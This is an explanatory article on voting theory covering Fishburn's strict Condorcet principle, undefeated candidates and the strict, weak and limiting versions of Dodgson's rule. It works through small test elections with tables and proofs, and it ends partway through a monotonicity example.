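# Fishburn's strict Condorcet principle: which voting rules let an undefeated candidate lose, and whether that matters

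## Undefeated candidates and Fishburn's principle

The strict Condorcet principle, a name the American decision theorist Peter Fishburn used in 1977, is a condition on voting rules for elections in which every voter ranks the candidates. If some candidates lose no head-to-head contest, though they may tie in some, the principle requires that those candidates win the election and nobody else does. Quite a few respectable voting rules violate it, including the rule of Charles Dodgson, the Oxford mathematician who wrote as Lewis Carroll. Dodgson's rule does satisfy the older and more famous condition that goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, which requires that a candidate who beats every rival outright win. The two conditions differ only when there are ties, so much of the argument about Fishburn's principle is about how much a tie should count.

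### Head-to-head contests

Here, a ballot ranks all the candidates without ties, so "BAC" means B first, A second and C third. The profile is the full list of ballots. A head-to-head contest between two candidates uses these same ballots to count how many voters rank each candidate above the other.

Fishburn (1973) describes a real case in *The Theory of Social Choice*. Two neighbouring church congregations merged and needed a name, and 175 members ranked five proposals. Name A beat B by 99 to 76, C and D by 118 to 57 each, and E by 138 to 37. Only 76 members, fewer than half, ranked A first, but a majority preferred A to each of the other names.

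A candidate in A's position is a strict Condorcet winner, meaning that more than half the voters prefer that candidate in each one-on-one comparison with a rival. There can be at most one, since two such candidates would have to beat each other. Condorcet argued in 1785 that this candidate is the best choice. The usual motivation, which *Condorcet-Consistent Choice* (2024) sets out, is stability. If anyone else takes office, a majority prefers the same replacement and could unite to remove the incumbent.

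Condorcet also saw that there may be no such candidate. Take three voters with the ballots ABC, BCA and CAB. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 2 to 1. This is a majority cycle, in which every candidate loses to another. If we count every possible profile once, 5.6% of the profiles with three voters and three candidates lack a strict Condorcet winner. With seven candidates, the share approaches 36.9% as the number of voters (kept odd) grows. Fishburn warns against reading these shares as probabilities, since real voters do not form their opinions at random.

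An undefeated candidate, or weak Condorcet winner, is one whom at least half the voters prefer to each rival. Every strict Condorcet winner is undefeated, but an undefeated candidate may have drawn some or all of their contests. The stability argument carries over rather well, because no majority prefers any single rival to an undefeated candidate, whereas a majority could overthrow a defeated candidate in favour of a rival it prefers.

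Many committees vote on options two at a time, with the winner of each vote going on to meet the next option. As Fishburn points out, a strict Condorcet winner survives this procedure in any order, because it wins every vote in which it appears. An undefeated candidate, however, can be eliminated when a vote is tied. Suppose two voters have the ballots BAC and CBA. The committee first votes on B against C, which is a 1–1 tie, and the chair chooses C. C then ties 1–1 with A, and the chair chooses A. A is elected, although both voters prefer B to A.

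### The two conditions

A voting rule takes a profile and returns a non-empty set of winners. If the set has more than one member, the rule has left a tie, which something else, such as a coin toss or a casting vote, must settle. Fishburn deliberately kept tie-breaking out of his theory, so when his principle calls for two winners, it requires that the rule itself not choose between them, not that both take office.

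Write *n* for the number of voters and *n*(*x*, *y*) for the number who prefer *x* to *y*. Then:

- *x* is a strict Condorcet winner if *n*(*x*, *y*) > *n*/2 for every rival *y*.
- *x* is undefeated if *n*(*x*, *y*) ≥ *n*/2 for every rival *y*. Call the set of all undefeated candidates *U*.
- A rule is Condorcet-consistent if, whenever a strict Condorcet winner *x* exists, the set of winners is {*x*}.
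- A rule obeys the strict Condorcet principle if, whenever *U* is not empty, the set of winners is exactly *U*.

The last condition implies the one before it. If *x* beats everyone, then everyone else has at least one defeat, so *U* is {*x*} and the principle requires *x* alone to win. Dodgson's rule shows that the reverse does not hold. It elects whoever needs the fewest swaps of neighbouring candidates on the ballots to become a strict Condorcet winner. A candidate who is already a strict Condorcet winner needs no swaps and everyone else needs at least one, so the rule is Condorcet-consistent. But on the ballots BAC and CBA it elects B alone, although C is also undefeated.

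The word "strict" in "strict Condorcet principle" describes the principle, not the winner. The principle requires a rule to elect all the undefeated candidates and no others. Dodgson's rule, for example, always elects a strict Condorcet winner when there is one, but it fails the strict Condorcet principle.

In his 1973 book, Fishburn presents the condition as something to examine, and says he will neither call the position untenable nor "conclude that it is the only sensible position." He describes a view on which a candidate is satisfactory only if undefeated, so that a group with no undefeated candidate must elect an unsatisfactory one. He also thought there might be widespread agreement that the winners should come from *U* whenever *U* has members. Both remarks support a weaker condition than the strict principle, which we can call the inclusion version: every winner must be undefeated.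 The full principle needs the further premise that a rule should not discriminate among undefeated candidates. This is less obvious, because one of them might have beaten nearly everyone while another merely drew every contest.

### Three test elections

Three small profiles separate most of the commonly discussed rules. Each table cell gives the votes for the row candidate, then the votes for the column candidate.

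**Election 1** has two voters, with rankings BAC and CBA. It comes from *Bypassing Combinatorial Protections* (Brandt, Brill and colleagues, 2015), which uses it as a single counterexample to several rules.

| | A | B | C | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0–2 | 1–1 | loses to B |
| B | 2–0 | – | 1–1 | undefeated |
| C | 1–1 | 1–1 | – | undefeated |

B and C are the only undefeated candidates, so the strict principle requires the winners to be {B, C}. A draws with C but loses to B, so drawing with an undefeated candidate is not enough to be undefeated.

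**Election 2** has four voters: WXABC, WXABC, ABCWX and XABCW.

| | W | X | A | B | C | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | – | 3–1 | 2–2 | 2–2 | 2–2 | undefeated |
| X | 1–3 | – | 3–1 | 3–1 | 3–1 | loses to W |
| A | 2–2 | 1–3 | – | 4–0 | 4–0 | loses to X |
| B | 2–2 | 1–3 | 0–4 | – | 4–0 | loses to X, A |
| C | 2–2 | 1–3 | 0–4 | 0–4 | – | loses to X, A, B |

W is the only undefeated candidate, so the strict principle requires {W}. There is no majority cycle. The case is uncomfortable because X has three clear wins to W's one and loses only to W. Fishburn gives a four-voter profile with the same structure.

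**Election 3** has six voters: WABC, WBCA, WCAB, ABCW, BCAW and CABW.

| | W | A | B | C | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | – | 3–3 | 3–3 | 3–3 | undefeated |
| A | 3–3 | – | 4–2 | 2–4 | loses to C |
| B | 3–3 | 2–4 | – | 4–2 | loses to A |
| C | 3–3 | 4–2 | 2–4 | – | loses to B |

Again only W is undefeated, but W ties with every other candidate, because half the voters rank W first and half rank W last. The other three form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 4 to 2. Barberà and Bossert (2023), in *Intermediate Condorcet Winners and Losers*, give a different set of six ballots with the same head-to-head results and use it to argue that being undefeated is a poor reason to elect a candidate.

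A rule that violates the principle in Election 2 or 3 must elect a defeated candidate, because W is the only undefeated candidate and a rule has to elect someone. In Election 1, a rule can violate the principle less severely, by electing only one of the two undefeated candidates.

Election 1 also illustrates a complaint that Fishburn himself raised. Suppose two candidates tie for the win, and then one voter moves one of them up a place, past a third candidate, and changes nothing else. One might want the candidate who rose to become the sole winner. This is a strong form of monotonicity, the idea that extra support should help. If the first voter in Election 1 changes BAC to BCA, C beats A by 2 to 0, but B and C still draw with each other and both are still undefeated. The strict principle therefore selects {B, C} both before and after the change, even though C has gained support.

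Fishburn noted that the strong monotonicity demand might appeal to people who want fewer ties, and that others would find it too strong, because B loses a share of the win although nobody has changed their mind about B against C. He also proved that, with at least three candidates and two voters, and with equal places on ballots allowed, no rule can meet this demand while also following the majority in two-candidate elections and ignoring any candidate whom every voter ranks below the same other candidate. His proof uses what is in effect Election 1 with different letters. Both voters rank A below B before and after the change, so A can be ignored. B and C then tie both times, with one vote each. Rewarding C would therefore mean giving up something more basic than Fishburn's principle.

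### The same words for different conditions

Sources seem to contradict each other on whether a given rule satisfies "weak Condorcet consistency", but some of the disagreement is only about terminology.

Fishburn changed his terms between 1973 and 1977. In 1973 he listed a "weak Condorcet condition", a "Condorcet condition" and a "strong Condorcet condition". The first is now called Condorcet consistency, the second is the inclusion version, and the third is the later strict principle. Today "weak Condorcet consistency" usually means his strong condition, whereas his weak condition concerns strict winners. He also mentioned in passing a looser requirement, that at least one undefeated candidate be among the winners. It follows from the inclusion version, but it neither implies Condorcet consistency nor follows from it. By 1977, according to Barberà and Bossert, he had split the strict principle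 into an "inclusive" and an "exclusive" Condorcet principle. When there are undefeated candidates, the inclusive principle requires all of them to win, and the exclusive principle allows no one else to win.

Brandt and colleagues require equality, call the condition "weakCondorcet-consistent", and say in a footnote that it is exactly Fishburn's strict principle. They also warn there that other authors use the term for rules that always elect all the undefeated candidates but may also elect others. A rule that declares every candidate a winner in every election would satisfy that looser definition, even though it is not Condorcet-consistent.

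Barberà and Bossert, by contrast, use the inclusion version for their "weak Condorcet winner consistency", so a rule may elect some undefeated candidates and leave out others. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) uses the same formulation. It notes that the meaning of "an undefeated candidate should win" is clear when there is one winner and one undefeated candidate, but that the right formulation "isn't obvious" when there are several of either.

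These readings allow different outcomes in Election 1. The strict principle allows only {B, C}. The inclusion version allows {B}, {C} or {B, C}. The containment reading allows {B, C} or {A, B, C}.

The term "weak Condorcet winner" can also mislead, because its definition varies. In *Weak Condorcet winner(s) revisited*, Felsenthal and Tideman (2014) define it as a candidate whom no majority ranks below any rival *and* who is not a strict Condorcet winner (they say "strong"), so the two kinds of winner never overlap. This makes a small practical difference. If a strict winner exists, nobody else is undefeated, so the profile has no weak winners by their definition. If no strict winner exists, their weak winners are just the undefeated candidates. A rule that elects weak winners is therefore no longer guaranteed to elect strict ones, and has to pass a separate test for each. They wrote the paper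 because the literature had become confused over which rules that elect strict winners also elect weak ones, and they added three rules that, as far as they knew, nobody had checked.

*An axiomatic derivation of Condorcet-consistent social decision rules* (Yonta Mekuko, Moyouwou and colleagues, 2021) uses "Condorcet winner" for anyone who wins or ties every contest, so its "Condorcet-consistent" rules are the ones that obey Fishburn's strict principle. Dodgson's rule, which most textbooks would call Condorcet-consistent, does not qualify under this definition. *Global Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, State-Salient Decision Rules and the Strict Condorcet* (2025) applies "strict" to the winner, and its "strict Condorcet choice rule" picks the candidate who beats everyone, on profiles that have one.

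A last variant is "weak Condorcet efficiency". *When ties are possible*, a 2023 article on three-candidate elections with an even number of voters, proves that Copeland's and Nanson's rules have this property. Yet Brandt and colleagues show that both rules elect only B in Election 1, which has three candidates and two voters. The two results are compatible only if weak Condorcet efficiency is a looser requirement than Fishburn's equality.

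| Source | Name of the condition | What it requires when undefeated candidates exist |
|---|---|---|
| Fishburn, 1973 | strong Condorcet condition | winners are exactly the undefeated |
| Fishburn, 1977 | strict Condorcet principle | winners are exactly the undefeated |
| Brandt and colleagues | weakCondorcet-consistency | winners are exactly the undefeated |
| Yonta Mekuko and colleagues | Condorcet-consistency | winners are exactly the undefeated |
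| Fishburn, 1973 | Condorcet condition | every winner is undefeated |
| Barberà and Bossert | weak Condorcet winner consistency | every winner is undefeated |
| Fishburn, 1973 | weak Condorcet condition | nothing, unless one candidate beats everyone |

### Why only even electorates matter

With complete rankings, every voter prefers one candidate to the other in every head-to-head contest, so *n*(*x*, *y*) + *n*(*y*, *x*) = *n*. A draw needs *n*/2 voters on each side, which is impossible when *n* is odd. An undefeated candidate has then beaten everyone, so *U* is either empty or contains only the strict Condorcet winner. The two conditions therefore require the same thing whenever the number of voters is odd, as it was with the 175 church members.

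The two conditions can give different results when the number of voters is even, but they don't always. For example, they agree in an election with a thousand voters and no exact draws. They differ when someone is undefeated but nobody has beaten everyone, which can happen in two ways. There may be several undefeated candidates, who must all draw with one another, as B and C do in Election 1. Or there may be a single undefeated candidate who draws with someone who loses to a third candidate, as W does in Elections 2 and 3.

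The argument about odd numbers holds only if no voter ranks candidates level. If level rankings are allowed, three voters can reproduce the pattern of Election 3. Fishburn gives such a profile, relabelled here with this report's letters. One voter ranks A top, then W and B level, then C; another ranks C top, then W and A level, then B; and the third ranks B top, then W and C level, then A. W draws 1–1 with each of the others, because one voter ranks the two level, while A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by 2 to 1.

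Equal places in a voter's ranking also complicate the definitions. If one of three voters prefers *x* to *y* and the other two are indifferent, *x* beats *y* 1–0, even though fewer than half the voters prefer *x*. Barberà and Bossert, who allow indifference, therefore compare the votes for *x* with the votes for *y* rather than with half the electorate. The two methods agree when every voter ranks all the candidates without ties.

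### Opinions along a line

Undefeated candidates always exist and are easy to find in single-peaked profiles. A profile is single-peaked if we can place the candidates on a line so that each voter has a favourite and likes candidates less and less as one moves away from it in either direction. The line might run from left to right in politics, or it might be a quantity, such as the number of years a university may employ an assistant professor before deciding on tenure, which is one of Fishburn's illustrations. Voters need not agree on the best point or on how to compare points on opposite sides of their favourites. Formally, Brandt and colleagues require that whenever *b* stands between *a* and *c*, a voter who prefers *a* to *b* also prefers *b* to *c*. The middle candidate of any three is therefore never last among the three on any ballot.

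Duncan Black, who introduced the model in the 1940s, found the undefeated candidates by ordering the voters according to the position of their favourites. With an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite is the strict Condorcet winner. With an even number, the undefeated candidates are the two middle voters' favourites and every candidate between them.

For the proof, let there be 2*k* voters, and let *l* and *r* be the favourites of voters *k* and *k* + 1, counting from the left.

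1. Take a candidate *x* at *l*, at *r* or between them, and any rival to the right of *x*. The first *k* voters all have favourites at *x* or to its left, so for them the rival is further off in the same direction, and they prefer *x*. That is half the electorate. Against a rival to the left, the last *k* voters prefer *x* for the mirror-image reason. So *x* is undefeated.
2. Take a candidate *x* to the right of *r*. The first *k* + 1 voters have favourites at *r* or to its left, so they all prefer *r* to *x*, and *x* loses. A candidate to the left of *l* loses to *l* in the same way.
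3. If *l* and *r* are the same candidate, then *k* + 1 voters prefer that candidate to any given rival, on whichever side the rival stands, and the candidate is a strict Condorcet winner.

Brandt and colleagues illustrate this with six voters and six candidates, numbered from left to right. The third voter's favourite is candidate 2 and the fourth voter's is candidate 4, so candidates 2, 3 and 4 are undefeated. Candidate 3 is nobody's favourite, but the strict principle still requires candidate 3 to share the win. People who judge elections by first choices may find this hard to accept.

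Election 1 is single-peaked on the line A, B, C. It has only two voters, so they are the two middle voters. Their favourites are B and C, and no candidate lies between them, so the undefeated candidates are again B and C.

On single-peaked profiles, some candidate is always undefeated, so the strict principle always applies, and any two rules that obey it return the same winners. Condorcet consistency determines the result only when the number of voters is odd or the two middle voters share a favourite. Brandt and colleagues think single-peakedness is a good rough description of many elections, from votes for the American presidency to hiring decisions in a university department, but they grant that some electorates care about several issues at once and that even a one-issue electorate may contain a few voters who decide on other grounds.

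Elections 2 and 3 are not single-peaked on any line. By the median result, a lone undefeated candidate in a single-peaked profile must be a strict Condorcet winner, and W is not one in either election. We can also see this directly from the ballots. In Election 2, each of W, X and A is ranked last of the three on some ballot, so none of them can lie between the other two. The same is true of A, B and C in Election 3.

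## Dodgson's rule and the price it puts on a tie

On the first test election, Dodgson's rule left an undefeated candidate out of the winners. The name "Dodgson's rule" is used for two different rules, and whether it breaks Fishburn's principle in general depends on which one is meant. Dodgson himself recommended neither for settling elections.

### What Dodgson proposed

Dodgson was a mathematics tutor at Christ Church, an Oxford college whose governing body voted on academic appointments and on the design of a new belfry. Between 1873 and 1876 he wrote three pamphlets on how such votes should work. The first recommended giving candidates points for their place on each ballot. McLean (2019) recounts in *Voting* that the college tried this, and a candidate named Becker came top with 48 points to Baynes's 47, but Baynes won a direct vote between them and was elected. In his second pamphlet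 Dodgson recommended head-to-head votes instead, with points used only if those votes gave no clear winner.

The third pamphlet, *A Method of Taking Votes on More than Two Issues* (1876), sets out a procedure for a meeting:

1. Each elector writes down a favourite option, and "no election" counts as an option. If more than half name the same one, the chairman puts it to the meeting.
2. Otherwise the electors rank all the options, and the chairman looks for one that has a majority over every other taken separately.
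3. If there is none, the majorities are "cyclical" and the meeting debates further. It may also strike out any option that every member of the cycle beats.
4. The chairman announces how many changes of votes each remaining option would need to get a majority over every other.
5. Electors may now alter their papers. If this removes the cycle, the earlier steps apply again. If nobody will make any further change and the cycle persists, there is no election.

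The Dodgson score comes from the count in step 4, which Dodgson used here only to inform electors before they reconsidered their votes. He had a legal reason for not letting it decide the winner. The college's ordinance gave the post to the candidate with "the greatest number of votes", and anyone elected out of a cycle would have lost to some other candidate. An elector who had not agreed to the method could then appeal against the result.

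Dodgson did use the count to criticise other methods. In one example, 23 electors rank four candidates, and the majorities form a cycle. Candidate *b* needs only 1 change to beat everyone, while *a* needs 5, *c* needs 6 and *d* needs 8. Electing whoever has the most first places would give the post to *a*. Repeatedly striking out the candidate with the fewest first places would give it to *c*. Dodgson comments that neither "ought to win".

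Scholars disagree about whether this is enough to make the rule Dodgson's. Caragiannis, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, in *Dodgson's Rule and Young's Rule*, describe electing the candidate with the fewest swaps as "what Dodgson himself defined". Green-Armytage (2023), in *A Dodgson-Hare Synthesis*, calls the label misleading because Dodgson never suggested that the count should decide a cycle, and traces the rule to Fishburn's 1973 book. Brandt, in *Some Remarks on Dodgson's Voting Rule*, quotes earlier doubts from Fishburn and Nicolaus Tideman. Fishburn admitted in 1977 that the name "may be a bit unfair", because Dodgson had proposed the count cautiously and as part of a longer procedure. Tideman wrote in 1987 that Dodgson used the rule only implicitly, to criticize other rules.

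The pamphlet mostly supports the doubters. Dodgson says more than once that a persistent cycle should end in no election. He also doesn't seem to have treated the count as a complete test of who deserves to win. In another of his examples, with 11 electors, *a* beats *b* by 6 to 5, *b* beats *c* by 6 to 5, and *c* beats *a* by 7 to 4. Dodgson thinks *c* has the strongest claim "if any one is to be elected", but the rule named after him would leave *b* and *c* tied because each needs one swap.

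### Two rules with one name

Fishburn turned the count into a voting rule in 1973. He counted "inversions", which are pairs of candidates whose order on a ballot changes. Changing ABCXY to AXBCY takes two inversions, because X moves ahead of B and C. It also takes two swaps of neighbours, since each swap reverses one pair. A candidate's score is the fewest inversions needed to make that candidate a strict Condorcet winner.

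Fishburn's 1977 paper, which contains the strict Condorcet principle, defines Dodgson's rule differently. As Brandt and colleagues point out, it counts only the swaps a candidate needs to become undefeated. Fishburn noted that this version, the weak Dodgson rule, obeys his principle. An undefeated candidate needs no swaps and scores zero, while a candidate who has lost a contest needs at least one. So if there are any undefeated candidates, they are the only ones with the lowest score.

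The strict version is now standard. *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections* (2010), for instance, defines the score by the swaps needed to become the Condorcet winner, and states that Dodgson's rule fails Fishburn's principle. This is true of the strict rule but false of the weak rule, which McCabe-Dansted, Pritchard and Slinko (2006) call simply "Dodgson" in *Approximability of Dodgson's Rule*, where "Condorcet winner" means a candidate who loses to nobody. Caragiannis and colleagues remark that some researchers study the weak rule without mentioning that it differs from the usual one. Below, "Dodgson's rule" without an adjective means the strict version.

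### What a draw costs

Suppose the number of voters *n* is even. A candidate needs at least *n*/2 + 1 votes to beat a rival. A candidate who ties with the rival has *n*/2 votes, which is one short. A candidate who loses by *d* votes has (*n* − *d*)/2, which is *d*/2 + 1 short.

Moving a candidate up one place gains one vote against the rival it passes and changes nothing against anyone else, so each missing vote requires at least one swap. Under the strict rule, a draw requires at least 1 swap and a defeat at least *d*/2 + 1. Under the weak rule, a draw requires none and a defeat at least *d*/2, a bound that McCabe-Dansted and colleagues prove in a form that also covers odd electorates. The score can be higher than the sum of these minimums, because a candidate sometimes has to climb past a rival it already beats to reach one it doesn't. That never happens in the three test elections, so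 we can add up the minimums there.

| Election | Strict scores | Strict winners | Weak scores | Weak winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B 1, C 2, A 3 | B | B 0, C 0, A 1 | B, C |
| 2 | X 2, W 3, A 3, B 6, C 9 | X | W 0, X 1, A 1, B 3, C 5 | W |
| 3 | W 3, A 3, B 3, C 3 | W, A, B, C | W 0, A 1, B 1, C 1 | W |

In Election 1 (BAC, CBA), B already beats A and needs one swap on the second ballot to beat C. C ties with both rivals and needs two swaps on the first ballot, to pass A and then B. Dodgson's rule therefore elects B alone. This violates the strict principle but not the inclusion version, and some writers think B alone is the right answer.

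The strict rule can leave undefeated candidates tied. Caragiannis and colleagues give a two-voter example with the ballots ABC and BAC. A and B draw with each other and both beat C, so each needs one swap and both win. In Election 1, by contrast, C has drawn twice and B only once.

Election 2 (WXABC, WXABC, ABCWX, XABCW) is worse for the strict rule. A majority is three of the four votes. W has three votes against X but only two each against A, B and C. It needs three swaps to gain the missing votes, which it can do by moving past C, B and A on the ABCWX ballot. X has three votes against each of A, B and C, and needs two more against W. W is directly above X on the first three ballots, so two swaps are enough. A needs three swaps, two on a WXABC ballot to pass X and W, and one on the XABCW ballot to pass X. X therefore wins, although W is the only undefeated candidate and beats X by 3 to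 1, so even the inclusion version fails.

It is hard to say what Dodgson would have made of this case, because the pamphlet's examples all have an odd number of electors and none includes a draw. Dodgson also assumes a chairman with a casting vote when he discusses votes between two options. If such a chairman preferred W to A, B and C, W would have a majority over everyone and no count would be necessary. A casting vote could not do this for X, who has no draws and loses to W by two votes.

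In Election 3 (WABC, WBCA, WCAB, ABCW, BCAW, CABW), a majority is four of the six votes. W is one vote short against each of the other candidates, and gains all three votes by moving from the bottom to the top of the ABCW ballot, which takes three swaps. A is two votes short against C and one short against W. A also needs three swaps, one to pass C on CABW and two to pass C and W on WCAB. B and C need three swaps each as well, because the ballots treat A, B and C symmetrically. All four candidates therefore tie, so W, who is undefeated, wins alongside three candidates who have each lost a contest.

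In all three elections, a candidate's strict score is the weak score plus one swap for every rival the candidate has failed to beat. In Election 2, W needs 3 swaps, all to turn draws into wins. X needs 1 swap to draw with W and 1 more to beat W.

Counting draws makes sense if the aim is to measure how far a candidate is from being a strict Condorcet winner, since a candidate with three draws is three votes short. But a draw adds one vote to that distance whether the electorate has four members or four million, while the number of swaps needed to overturn a defeat depends on the margin in votes. A defeat by the same percentage margin therefore takes far more swaps to overturn in a large electorate than in a small one.

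### Copying the ballots

Replacing each ballot in Election 2 with *k* identical ballots gives an electorate of 4*k* voters. Opinion divides in the same proportions, so every head-to-head contest has the same outcome. A majority is now 2*k* + 1 votes.

W has 2*k* votes against each of A, B and C, so W is still one vote short against each and needs three swaps on a single ballot. X has *k* votes against W and is *k* + 1 short. W is directly above X on 3*k* ballots, which is enough for X to gain each missing vote with one swap, so X needs *k* + 1 swaps. By the same reasoning, A needs *k* + 2.

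| Copies of each ballot | Voters | W | X | A | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | X |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 4 | W, X |
| 3 | 12 | 3 | 4 | 5 | W |
| *k* ≥ 3 | 4*k* | 3 | *k* + 1 | *k* + 2 | W |

X wins with four voters, but W wins with twelve voters who hold the same opinions in the same proportions. The result changes sooner in Election 3. With *k* copies of each voter, W still needs three swaps while A, B and C need *k* + 2 each, so W wins alone once there are two copies.

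A voting rule is homogeneous if copying every ballot the same number of times never changes the result. Most theorists regard this as a very mild requirement. Brandt quotes John Smith, who found it hard to imagine how a collective preference could change if each voter were replaced by several voters with identical opinions. Brandt also quotes Hannu Nurmi, who worries that if a representative body uses a rule that is not homogeneous, the outcome can depend on the number of representatives as well as on how well their views match those of the voters.

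Requiring a swap to break each draw can also change the result when nobody is undefeated. In Brandt's example, twelve voters rank four candidates. A beats B and D but loses to C by 8 to 4. D draws with B and C and loses to A by 7 to 5. A needs three swaps to reach seven votes against C. D needs four, two against A and one for each draw, so A wins. If we triple every ballot, A needs seven swaps but D needs only six, because each draw still takes only one swap to break, so D wins. Under the weak rule, D needs one swap in the original election and A needs two, so D wins before and after the tripling.

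In Election 1, by contrast, B wins alone however many times we copy the two ballots, because B always has one draw and needs one swap, while C has two draws and needs two swaps. Homogeneity therefore gives us no reason to object to this result. The copying argument is a strong objection to electing X in Election 2, but someone who thinks B and C should share the win in Election 1 needs a different argument.

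### Fishburn's limiting version

Fishburn's remedy in 1977 was to measure the score per copy. Write *S*(*x*, *q*) for the Dodgson score of candidate *x* after every ballot has become *q* identical ballots. Rothe, Spakowski and Vogel (2001), in *Exact Complexity of the Winner Problem for Young Elections*, state the new score as

*S*\*(*x*) = lim *S*(*x*, *q*)/*q*, as *q* grows without limit.

The candidate with the lowest *S*\* wins. In Election 2, W's score is 3/*q*, which tends to 0, while X's is (*q* + 1)/*q*, which tends to 1. In Election 1, B's score is 1/*q* and C's is 2/*q*. Both tend to 0, so B and C tie, although they do not tie under the strict rule for any finite number of copies.

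This holds for every profile. The limiting score is zero for undefeated candidates and for nobody else:

1. Let *x* be undefeated in an election with *m* candidates. After copying, *x* is at most one vote short against each rival, and there are *m* − 1 rivals. For each rival that *x* has drawn with, some ballot places that rival above *x*, and lifting *x* past the rival on that ballot takes at most *m* − 1 swaps. So *x* never needs more than (*m* − 1)² swaps, whatever *q* is. Dividing a number with a fixed ceiling by *q* gives a limit of zero.
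2. Let *x* lose to some rival by *d* votes in the original election. After copying, *x* loses by *qd* votes. Each swap past that rival reduces the margin by two, and no other swap affects it, so *x* needs more than *qd*/2 swaps. The score per copy is therefore always above *d*/2, and its limit is at least one half.

If undefeated candidates exist, then, they all score zero and everyone else scores more. The limiting version obeys the strict principle.

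The same two bounds apply to the strict rule in finite electorates. With an even number of voters, every defeat is by at least two votes, so after *k* copies a defeated candidate needs at least *k* + 1 swaps. An undefeated candidate never needs more than (*m* − 1)² swaps. If an undefeated candidate exists, every winner under the strict rule must therefore be undefeated once *k* reaches (*m* − 1)². With five candidates, 16 copies are always enough, although Election 2 needed only three. Enough copies will always make the strict rule satisfy the inclusion version, but Election 1 shows that they may never make it satisfy the full principle.

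The strict and weak scores give the same result in the limit. *Dodgson's Rule Approximations and Absurdity* (McCabe-Dansted, 2010) shows that they differ by at most the same (*m* − 1)², however large the electorate, so the gap disappears in the limit when we divide by *q*. The paper also describes the limiting version without any copying, by allowing swaps on a fraction of a ballot. This description requires the weak target, which counts a tie as enough. If B had to beat C outright in Election 1, swapping them on a hundredth of the second ballot would be enough, but so would a two-hundredth, and so on, so there would be no smallest amount. If a tie is enough, the smallest amount is zero.

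The limiting version differs from the weak rule, which counts whole swaps and so is not homogeneous either. Rothe and colleagues report that Fishburn showed this with an example of seven voters and eight candidates. Rounding causes the problem. With seven voters, overturning a 4–3 defeat takes one swap. If we double the ballots, the defeat becomes 8–6, and one swap is still enough for a draw. A 6–1 defeat takes three swaps to overturn, but after doubling it becomes 12–2 and takes five to draw. Compare a candidate who has four 4–3 defeats with a candidate who has one 6–1 defeat, and suppose neither needs any wasted swaps. The first needs four swaps and the second needs three. After doubling, the first still needs four but the second needs five, so their order reverses.

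McCabe-Dansted argues that the limiting version expresses the idea behind Dodgson's count better than the usual rule does. He follows Peyton Young, who called it an "absurdity" for a result to depend on copying the electorate. This seems right if the count is supposed to measure how close a candidate is to winning, since a group of voters and three copies of that group hold the same opinions. The argument also doesn't assume Fishburn's principle. Measuring Dodgson's count per voter produces a rule that obeys the principle.

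The limiting version is also easier to compute. Finding the winner under the strict rule can be extremely hard when there are many candidates and voters, but Rothe and colleagues show that linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the limiting winner efficiently. McCabe-Dansted expects that a modern computer could trivially compute the scores for 100 million voters and five candidates. But Brandt notes that even this version can penalise a candidate for gaining support, elect someone from outside the Smith set, and change its winner when clones enter.

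## Four further defects of Dodgson's rule

Besides breaking Fishburn's condition, Dodgson's rule has four failures that Brandt collects from the literature, with a small profile for each. Copying every ballot can change the winner. A winner who gains support can lose. A candidate who loses every head-to-head contest can win. Adding a near-duplicate of one candidate can shift the win between two other candidates.

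The weak Dodgson rule satisfies the strict principle but still has all four defects. The principle applies only when some candidate is undefeated, and in those cases the weak rule already mostly avoids the defects. An undefeated candidate stays undefeated if we copy every ballot or if voters rank that candidate higher, and always belongs to the Smith set, the smallest group whose members each beat everyone outside it. The defects arise when every candidate has lost to someone, so the principle does not prevent them.

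When the number of voters is odd, there are no draws, so the strict and weak rules give every candidate the same score. Any failure of one is then a failure of the other.

### Homogeneity

In the earlier twelve-voter example, tripling the ballots changes the winner from A to D under the strict rule. The weak rule elects D both times, so the example does not count against it.

Fishburn, who discovered the problem in 1977, gave the example with seven voters and eight candidates mentioned earlier. Felsenthal's *Review of Paradoxes Afflicting Various Voting Procedures* (2010) appears to reprint the same profile. The ballots are ABCDXEFG, GABCXDEF, FGABXCDE, EFGAXBCD, DEFGXABC, CDEFXGAB and BCDEXFGA. X is fifth on every ballot, and the other seven candidates rotate through the remaining places.

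X loses to each of the seven other candidates by 4 to 3, so it is one vote short against each and needs seven swaps. A beats B, C and D but loses to E by 4 to 3, to F by 5 to 2 and to G by 6 to 1. It is short by one, two and three votes, so it needs six swaps. The circle gives B to G the same score as A, so A to G tie for the win and X loses.

| Copies of each ballot | Voters | Strict score, A to G | Strict score, X | Weak score, A to G | Weak score, X |
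|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 14 | 12 | 14 | 9 | 7 |
| 3 | 21 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 14 |

With three copies, X wins alone under both rules. X now loses each of its defeats by 12 to 9, and overturning one takes two votes rather than three, so rounding favours the candidate with many narrow defeats. The weak rule already switches to X at two copies.

Felsenthal uses the profile to show that Dodgson's rule can elect a candidate who loses every contest. He gives X a score of four, because X could climb from fifth place to first on a single ballot. This count is wrong, because the climb takes X past only four of its seven rivals, and X needs to gain a vote against each of the seven. X does not win the original election, but it wins the tripled one while still losing every contest, so Felsenthal's conclusion is right.

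### Monotonicity

A rule is monotonic if a winner who rises on some ballots, while everything else stays fixed, remains a winner. This is much weaker than the condition discussed with Election 1, which required extra support to break a tie. Fishburn wrote in 1982 that he knew of no serious challenge to monotonicity in the literature. He also proved that Dodgson's rule satisfies it with three candidates but not with four. Brandt reproduces Fishburn's example, which has 43 voters.

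| Voters | Ballot before | Ballot after |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | CADB | CADB |
| 9 | BDCA | BDCA |
| 9 | ABDC | ABDC |
| 5 | ACBD | ACBD |
| 5 | BACD | ABCD |

A majority is 22. Before the change, A beats B by 29 to 14, B beats C by 23 to 20, and C beats A by 24 to 19. D loses to all three. A is three votes short against C, and C is directly above A on all 24 ballots that rank C higher, so A needs three swaps.

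C is only two votes short against B, but every ballot that places B above C has another candidate between them. C therefore needs two swaps per vote, or four in all. B needs eight swaps and D needs more, so A wins.

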